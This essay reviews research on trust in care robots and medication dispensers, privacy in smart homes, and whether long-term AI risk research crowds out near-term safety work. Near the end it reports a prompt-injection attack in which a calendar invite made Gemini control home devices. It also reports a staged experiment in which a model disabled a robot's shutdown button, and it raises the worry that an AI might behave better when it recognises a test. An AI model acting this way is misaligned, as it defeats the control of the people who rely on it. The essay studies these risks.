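Serena Booth's experiment answers the Milgram objection better, because its participants did not know they were taking part in research. She sent a robot to the locked doors of Harvard student residences, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Over 72 trials, individuals admitted it 19% of the time and groups 71%, according to Robohub. When it carried cookies, individuals let it in about as often as groups did. People who felt threatened by the robot were as likely to help it as those who did not. No experimenter gave orders, so obedience to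 one can't explain these results. The low rate for individuals also shows that people don't simply do whatever a robot asks.

The robot's authority is also a doubtful explanation. Robinette's team suggested that their robot had become an "authority figure" in the emergency. But in an experiment with 32 people, participants were more willing to accept help from the humanoid robot Pepper when it assisted a human in charge than when it was in charge itself, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. That experiment did not involve an emergency, so authority may still matter under pressure.

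The two famous experiments are therefore weak evidence that people overestimate robots, but good evidence that people may follow a robot despite its visible faults. This matters in care whatever their reasons for following it. A resident may assume that the care home has checked its robot, much as some participants assumed that the university would not let them come to harm. Salem and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning robot that reminds a person with dementia to take the same dose several times.

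Few of these participants were old, and none of the experiments tested frail people. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of 17 people whose average age was 73. A small humanoid robot told each of them which supplement to take. For ten of them, it named the wrong one and then corrected itself. Their trust averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the seven who saw no error. Some participants met a "warm" robot, which offered a handshake and apologised with its hand on its chest. Warmth made almost no difference after an error, with trust averaging 3.12 for the warm robot and 3.11 for the cold one. Some groups had only three or four people, so these figures are suggestive at most. The participants also knew not to swallow anything, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken the wrong pill.

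### A dose that nobody saw

A medication dispenser can mislead people even when its sensor works perfectly. Suppose a man is due to take 60 doses in a month. He opens the box 57 times, but six of those times he leaves the tablets on the table. The sensor correctly records 57 openings, but the app counts each one as a dose taken. It therefore shows that he took 95% of his doses when the true figure is 85%, and it shows only three of his nine missed doses.

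His daughter used to phone every evening, and she caught two out of three missed doses that way. She stops calling because the app looks more precise than his memory.

| How the daughter checks | Missed doses she finds, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Calls only | 6 |
| App only | 3 |
| App and calls | 7 |

The app would have helped if she had kept calling. Because she used it instead of calling, she now finds half as many missed doses as before. The mistake is assuming that an opened box means the dose was taken, since no component has failed. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) warns about this assumption.

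You and Zhou built a prototype that recognises medicines and logs doses, and compared three versions. The first asked the user to confirm each record before saving it. The second saved the record and offered an undo button. The third worked automatically, with no confirmation step or undo button. Participants used placebos or empty containers to act out a dose on time, a late dose and a wrong medicine. Of 53 people recruited, 32 tried all three versions.

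| | Confirm first | Log with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Trust and reliance (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (1 to 5, higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People liked the fully automatic version least, although it interrupted them least. It also started the recognition on its own and had no undo button, so the experiment can't show whether people disliked the automation itself or one of these other differences. One of the statements about autonomy was "I can undo or override system actions easily", which almost guaranteed the automatic version a low score. The differences in trust were small, and a single session in a research setting can't show how trust would develop over years.

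Full automation was more popular in the interviews with older participants than in the ranking. Five of the 11 interviewees preferred it, three preferred undo and three preferred confirmation. Those who wanted full automation mentioned poor memory or difficulty pressing small buttons. A confirmation step adds a task that someone with shaky hands may fail to complete. Several of the five still wanted to confirm unusual events, such as a change in dose. Only three of the 32 people in the comparison ranked full automation first, so at least two of the five either had not completed the comparison or gave a different answer in the interview.

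You and Zhou propose setting the degree of automation by how routine an action is and how much harm a mistake could do. Applied to the man with the dispenser, the scheme might look like this:

| Event | Suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dose is due | Automatic reminder | It is routine, and a needless reminder does little harm |
| He opens the box | Automatic record of "box opened", with undo | It happens every day, and he may have opened the box by accident |
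| He picks up the wrong medicine | Warning, and no record until he confirms | It is rare and could be dangerous |
| The record shows a missed dose, or two openings close together | A call from his daughter or a carer, with a pharmacist's advice if needed | The sensor can't tell whether he took the tablets, and he may not remember |
| Someone changes the prescription or shares the records | Explicit consent, and a clinician's approval for the prescription | A mistake could last for months |

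Each control can fail. If the man presses undo by mistake, the app may list the dose as missed and remind him again, and he could take it twice. Undo should therefore correct the record without releasing more tablets. Confirmation can become a habit, as nudging the steering wheel did for Tesla drivers, and a man with dementia may confirm a dose he has forgotten to take. Because confirming a dose doesn't prove that he swallowed it, a person has to check now and then, for example by counting the remaining tablets each week. The daughter should keep checking even while the app reports no problems, since the app never listed six of the nine missed doses as missed.

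### Trust between people who share a home

In a smart home, one person often installs the devices and others live with them. A husband may trust the heating system to save money while his wife wakes up cold and doesn't know how to override it. The person who controls the account can also use it against the others. The New York Times reported in 2018 on people whose abusive partners changed lock codes and turned thermostats up remotely. In such cases the devices work as designed, so making them more reliable would not prevent the abuse.

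Care settings involve staff, relatives and clinicians as well as the resident, and their interests can conflict. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that care staff wanted a robot to report on a resident's condition when handing the resident over. It also found that confidentiality was central to building trust, because residents may reveal their weaknesses to the robot. A resident who tells the robot at night that she is afraid of a nurse may not want the morning report to mention it, but someone needs to know. Designers need to tell residents in advance what the robot will report and to whom.

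Monitoring also covers people who never agreed to it. A camera that a daughter installs to protect her mother records the home carer's whole shift. It may deter abuse or disprove a false accusation, but it can make the carer feel watched during intimate work. In a nursing home, a camera may also film a roommate. Texas law lets residents install cameras in their rooms but requires a roommate's consent.

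The people who make a device may also see more than its owner expects. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of giving employees and contractors needless access to customers' videos. It alleged that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, some from bedrooms and bathrooms. Outsiders can also break in. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse through their speakers. The newest home robots may need people to look through their cameras to complete some chores. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot Neo in 2025, it said that remote staff could guide Neo through chores it had not yet learned.

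Owners also depend on the maker's servers, sometimes without realising it. In late 2024 the company behind Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they needed its cloud service to hold a conversation. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run a substitute service, but parents still had to explain to their children why the robot might stop talking. When iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, its main manufacturer took it over and the app kept working.

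Short outages matter too. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. An outage is a nuisance for a lamp but can be dangerous for a fall alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep running locally when the connection fails, and that the device show which services are unavailable. A buyer can test for both by switching off the router before relying on the device.

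### Robots that appear to care

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that companion robots for older people are deceptive. They thought the comfort these robots give depends on a person's mistaken belief that the robot cares, and that caring for people includes helping them see the world as it is. They also expected institutions to use robots to save on staff, which would leave residents with even less human company. Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised similar concerns in 2012. They added that treating an adult like a child with a toy could damage her dignity, but they also saw that robots could give people more independence.

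One reply is that comfort does not always depend on a false belief. People cry at films about characters they know are invented, and someone can enjoy stroking a robotic seal while knowing it is a machine. This reply is weaker for a person with advanced dementia, who may not be able to keep the distinction in mind. Even then, correcting her may distress her and achieve nothing, since she may soon forget it. The case for honesty is stronger when a false belief could affect a decision. For example, a man who thinks his robot will notice if he becomes ill may stop calling his doctor.

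Designers can also choose how much affection a robot expresses. The warm robot in Giorgi and colleagues' experiment told people "I am always here for you", which was untrue in any ordinary sense. When the robots made no errors, trust averaged 4.11 for the warm robot and 3.33 for the equally competent cold one. The two groups had only seven people in total, so the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the affectionate manner raised trust without making the robot more dependable. An 80-year-old woman who met the cold robot called it efficient but said it could not show the empathy that older people need.

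Robotic companionship has modest benefits. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group received Paro, a robotic seal that moves and responds to touch, another received the same seal switched off, and a third received their usual care. People with the working seal were more engaged than those with the switched-off one, and video recordings showed more pleasure and less agitation than under usual care. However, a standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the three groups. Some of the comfort therefore came from having something soft to hold, which doesn't mislead anyone into thinking it cares about them.

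Whether robots reduce human contact depends on how staff use them. A robotic seal like Paro can give a carer and a resident something to talk about, or keep the resident quiet while the carer is elsewhere. Wright found that robots often made extra work in the Japanese care home. Staff had to watch residents while they used Paro, and one resident grew so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

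People sometimes want less human contact. Some of You and Zhou's interviewees liked full automation partly because it reduced their reliance on relatives, and many people would prefer a machine to a stranger for help in the bathroom. The objection to replacing human contact is strongest when an institution replaces it to save money and the resident has nobody else to talk to, and much weaker when the person has chosen the replacement and can change her mind. To test the Sparrows' prediction directly, a care home could record how many minutes staff and visitors spend with each resident before and after it introduces companion robots.

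### What the rules check

Several sets of rules apply to these machines, and a product's description can decide which of them it has to meet.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Physical hazards of personal care robots | Voluntary standard, first published in 2014 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machinery, including its software | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 directive applies until then |
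| EU Medical Device Regulation | Safety and performance for a stated medical purpose | Applies since May 2021; some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Makers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026; the main duties apply from 11 December 2027 |
| UK product security rules | Passwords, contact for reporting flaws, stated update period | In force since April 2024 |

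The safety standard ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. The hazards it lists include a robot's shape, noise, movement and wrong autonomous decisions. Salem and colleagues point out that the 2014 version does not consider hazards from relying on a robot too much or too little. They also note that household robots, unlike cars, are not required to have regular safety inspections, even though a robot could work correctly for two years and then make a serious mistake.

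The Machinery Regulation requires makers to assess the risks of their machines, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. This could include an exhausted carer leaving someone alone with a lifting robot, but the assessment will cover that risk only if the maker and any outside assessor think of it. Makers must also protect safety functions from tampering and, where people share a space with a machine, consider the psychological stress it may cause. They can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body has to check systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform safety functions. The regulation excludes many ordinary household appliances, so a robot vacuum generally falls under electrical and radio-equipment rules instead.

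Whether medical-device law covers a product depends on what the maker says the product is for. A box that reminds people to take tablets may not be covered, while similar hardware that recommends a change of dose probably would be. Makers of medical devices need clinical evidence, and an independent body has to check the riskier devices. Users may not see this difference, because two dispensers sold in the same shop can have the same sensor and app even though only one maker has had to show that its product works for a medical purpose.

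The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to design connected products securely and fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Medical devices fall outside the act because their own law has security requirements. Britain's simpler rules ban universal default passwords and make companies state how long they will provide security updates, but do not set a minimum period.

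None of these rules guarantees that a maker will keep running the servers a robot needs to talk. The Cyber Resilience Act does require a company that is about to close and can no longer meet its duties to warn users and the authorities, which gives a family time to find a replacement. Security rules also don't address the daughter's mistake. Her father's dispenser could have a strong password, current software and an accurate sensor, and the app could still list a dose as taken when the tablets were on the table.

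## Whether long-term AI risk draws attention away from this research

Some critics think safety research has begun to treat problems such as a medication app that misses a few doses as trivial compared with human extinction. They say that concern about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, takes money, talent and attention from harms that machines already cause. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the Distraction Argument. For it to hold for cars, drones and care robots, research on them must get less attention than long-term risk does, and long-term risk must be the cause. The first condition depends on whether attention is measured by papers, money, staff, policy or press coverage.

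### Counting papers

An early count of papers suggested that long-term risk was not taking most of the attention. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019. Most of the growth was in interpretability, which tries to make an AI system's workings understandable. Two topics that they linked to long-term goals got less attention: interruptibility, or whether people can safely switch a system off, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured goal without doing what its designers wanted. They also warned that their count missed some long-term work because much of it appeared on blogs or stayed unpublished.

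Silva (*Whose Safety?*, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers on the safety of highly capable AI rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or attacking them to find weaknesses. Some of that work also bears on catastrophic risk, so 28 is a low estimate of the number of papers relevant to it.

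Silva classed work on the reliability of narrow systems separately, and none of the ten conferences specialises in robots, transport or human factors (the study of how people work with machines). The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, provides a wider count. The table combines ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* with the country figures in ETO's *AI safety*.

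| English-language articles, 2019–2024 | Total | Growth, US authors | Growth, Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (self-driving and related topics) | About 23,000 | 28% | 268% |
| AI safety, broadly defined | About 56,000 | 66% | 365% |

The AI safety total is estimated from 11,829 articles by American authors, which make up 21% of it. It is clearly the larger of the two totals, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a broad definition that includes everything commonly linked to safety or security. Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most AI safety articles, ahead of Nvidia. Some articles may well belong in both rows.

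Research on trust is much smaller than either. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) identified 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. Of these, 148 came from human-robot interaction, 48 from transport and 34 from human factors. The review excluded automation that does not learn, and therefore much of the older work on autopilots and control rooms. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024) started from 936 documents on trust or risk in autonomous vehicles, drawn from engineering, social science, marketing and business. Mehrotra and colleagues searched specifically for work on appropriate trust and found 65 papers from about a decade.

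These searches cover different years and venues, so 65 and 28 are not directly comparable. But researchers who study calibrated trust and those who study scheming AI can both say, with some justification, that hardly anyone works on their subject.

### Money and staff

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated in November) gives more recent figures, many of them best guesses from public information. It reports that the philanthropic adviser Longview alone directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $1 billion to all causes that year, but the bulletin's author could not find out how much went to AI safety in unpublished grants. *SFF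 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund put 86% of its $34 million into AI, or about $29 million.

UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* describes a £33 million, multi-year British public programme on making autonomous systems trustworthy. One charitable adviser now directs more money to AI safety in a year than this programme had in total.

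Counting companies' own spending could easily reverse the comparison. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in 2024. Most of that was for building and running the business, but a small fraction would exceed all the grants above. Carmakers and drone companies also pay for testing that they never describe as safety research, and AI companies have internal safety teams. Nobody can say which side spends more overall without a breakdown of these budgets, though charities probably give more to long-term risk and industry probably spends more on vehicle safety.

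Staff numbers are also uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, but this figure relies on guesses about what share of the staff at some organisations worked on safety. No similar count covers the engineers, psychologists and inspectors who work on vehicles, drones and robots.

### Two communities with one name

*A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, helps to explain the conflicting impressions. Ward, who had worked on the university's programme for assuring autonomous systems, described two communities, both of which call their work AI safety. One is made up of safety engineers, who set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them. The other, which is newer, studies AI that could become more capable than people. Its standard example,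 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

They also publish in different places. The papers that Mehrotra and colleagues found appeared most often in human factors publications and at the main conference on human-robot interaction. A quarter of the studies in Benk and colleagues' review cite Lee and See's paper in the journal *Human Factors*. To people who follow that literature, the field looks steady and has a shared theory, but those who follow machine-learning conferences see "safety" becoming a subject about language models and may conclude that nobody studies drivers any more.

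Researchers at AI conferences are also divided between AI safety and AI ethics, which covers present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers in the two fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. Roytburg and Miller did not measure links to human factors research.

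Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions of the field. It could cover all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, only work on catastrophic risks from future systems, or only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. The choice changes which projects count:

| Project | Any harm from AI | Catastrophic risk | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
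| A driver monitor that recognises a phone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A study of residents who overtrust a care robot | Yes | No | Only if it feeds a hazard analysis |
| A philosophical argument that advanced AI would resist shutdown | Yes | Yes | No |
| A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the first definition. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult, so a narrow definition can exclude people whose advice would be useful. They seem right about consultation, but their argument is less help with a budget, because a funder who accepts the broad definition still has to choose between the driver monitor and the weapons test. Grouping both under one broad label, as ETO's total does, can also make that choice harder to see.

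### The case for putting long-term risk first

The main argument is about scale. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of losing everyone means 400 million expected deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year and would take more than 300 years to kill as many. Even if the researchers' estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still more than three years of road deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

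Extinction also can't be corrected afterwards, whereas Waymo could change its software after its cars misread a towed truck. Regulators learn from crashes, courts award damages, and insurers charge more for dangerous products. Cars and aircraft were regulated long before they had autonomous software, while rules for the most capable general AI are recent and incomplete. General AI is advancing fast, which leaves less time to prepare. If so few people work on the central problems, one more researcher may achieve more there than in a field with thousands.

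The argument is weakest in its last step, which infers the value of working on a risk from the size of that risk. Suppose a thousand researchers could lower the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. Suppose they could instead cut road deaths by half a percent for ten years, saving 60,000. The long-term work would save about thirteen times as many lives, but only if the assumed reduction in extinction risk is roughly right. If the researchers achieved a twentieth of that reduction, road safety work would save more. Nobody could tell from the outcome which reduction they had achieved, whereas road deaths can be counted every year.

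The point about regulators is also weaker than it looks, because NHTSA is more than fifty years old and is still only researching driver monitoring.

### The case for more near-term work

People are already being hurt, and researchers can test whether a remedy works. They can check whether a better driver monitor detects phone use, and a care home can count falls before and after it installs a sensor. Results like these let researchers abandon bad ideas, which is much harder when the system they worry about does not exist yet.

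*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that the emphasis on extinction may have overshadowed decades of engineering progress. It reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorts the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on a blurred or unusual image. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction or modifying its own code. Many of the methods come from older disciplines. For example, research on keeping a learning robot within safe limits draws on control theory, which engineers developed to keep machines stable.

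They argue that treating extinction as the field's defining concern may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety work involves, and make people who doubt the forecasts resist any safety measures. For example, a transport ministry that thinks AI safety is only about superintelligence may not consult safety specialists about robotaxis.

Their review is stronger evidence that practical research has lost recognition than that less of it is being done. It found a great deal of practical work, so talk of extinction had not prevented researchers from doing it. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where researchers who study long-term risk publish much of their work, which makes practical topics look more dominant than they are.

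Companies that build general AI may pay too little attention to how it is used after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate research on the safety and reliability of generative AI concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while risks after deployment consistently received low priority. The studies of drivers who learned to silence a warning within a month suggest that these risks deserve more attention.

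The two priorities can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. That gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to work on some present harms, though probably not on minor navigation faults in home robots.

### Does one crowd out the other?

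*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the Distraction Argument into steps. Critics say, for instance, that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. They then need to show that the talk caused the increase and that the increase distracted from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster AI development then made people worry about extinction.

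Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of an AI catastrophe reduce public concern about AI's present harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group considered these harms more likely than catastrophe.

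One result did suggest that long-term risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much impact present harms would have by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

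A few headlines only weakly approximate years of news coverage, and the present harms in the study were not mainly crashes or faulty care robots. Still, if anything, the public seems hard to distract from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that campaign on or study technology policy, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They found that concern rises more in response to messages about immediate harms such as lost jobs.

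Institutions could behave differently, because a ministry has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which do not settle whether long-term risk diverts funding, expertise or regulatory attention. The available trends offer little evidence of crowding out. In Silva's conference data, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and from about 5% to 6% of the total, while safety papers multiplied. ETO's count of autonomy articles more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. The UN forum in Geneva agreed its rules for driverless vehicles in 2026, while governments were also debating superintelligence.

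Trust research has grown, but it might have grown faster without competition from long-term AI risk. General AI is a more likely competitor, however. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%, compared with 165% for autonomy. A robotics student who switches to language models may be drawn by jobs and excitement rather than by concern about extinction. Charitable giving to long-term risk is also unlikely to have taken money from trust research, because a donor who gives to prevent extinction would probably not have funded driver-monitoring studies instead. The records of public research councils would be better evidence, because they could show whether councils turned down good proposals on trust in machines after moving money to long-term risk.

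### Which methods transfer

Safety engineering has already given general AI one of its main tools, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that their number rose sharply from 2024. The argument sometimes has to differ between the two fields. A developer can argue that a language model is safe because it can't help anyone build a weapon, but a carmaker can't argue that a car is unable to cause serious harm, because any car that can carry passengers at 65 miles an hour can also kill someone.

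Hazard analysis transfers more directly. Ward's York post mentions Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. An engineer might use it to ask what happens if a car's brake command comes too late, or if an AI agent managing a company's files receives the command to stop after it has started deleting them. Research on supervision is also relevant, since someone who approves an agent's actions all day may stop checking them, much as drivers of Level 2 cars stop watching the road.

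Research on long-term AI risk can also help people who design and certify these systems. A designer familiar with work on reward hacking would know that a delivery robot rewarded for each parcel it puts down might leave every parcel in the hallway. Interpretability could help a certifier find out why a neural network missed a pedestrian.

However, success with a narrow machine may not carry over to a more powerful one. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 research agenda, Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned that techniques which fail to scale to more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. Testing may be one such technique. Three thousand staged encounters with a stopped vehicle are informative because a car's detector does not distinguish staged encounters from real ones. A general AI system might recognise a test and behave better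 during it, in which case even a long record of good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Human judgment could also fail to scale. A driver can see when her car drifts out of its lane, but she may not spot an error in a plan written by a system that knows far more than she does. Researchers who study long-term AI risk have proposed having two AI systems debate, so that a person only has to judge which one defended its answer better. Juric and colleagues raised a related worry that a system could give an explanation that is plausible, wrong and harmful.

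Failures with these systems are a safer basis than successes for predicting how people will handle more capable ones. If people can't reliably supervise a car that only steers and controls its speed, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a system that works faster and on more subjects.

### General models in cars and robots

Narrow machines are becoming harder to separate from general AI because companies now put general-purpose models inside them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, which adapts its Gemini model to control robots, along with a set of questions for testing whether a robot recognises unsafe instructions. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a family of driving models that generate reasons for their manoeuvres in words. A certifier can check whether a manoeuvre was safe, but needs interpretability research to check whether the stated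 reason was the real one.

A machine with such a model inside may still have a narrow job. A care robot that only fetches drinks has a limited operational design domain, even if its language model can discuss tax law. But the model adds its own weaknesses. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed this in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the day's events, the assistant read the hidden text and operated devices in a smart home, including the lights, the shutters and a boiler. A conventional test of the devices would have found nothing wrong, because they worked as designed. Google added defences after the researchers reported the attack.

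Even interruptibility, one of the neglected long-term topics in Juric and colleagues' count, now has a physical example. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog. In some trials, when the model detected a person pressing the shutdown button, it changed the code so that the button would not work. The demonstration was staged, and the button depended on software the model could edit. Engineers have long fitted machinery with emergency stops wired to cut power to the motors, which no model can rewrite. This would work for a robot dog or a vacuum cleaner, but it would make a drone in flight fall.
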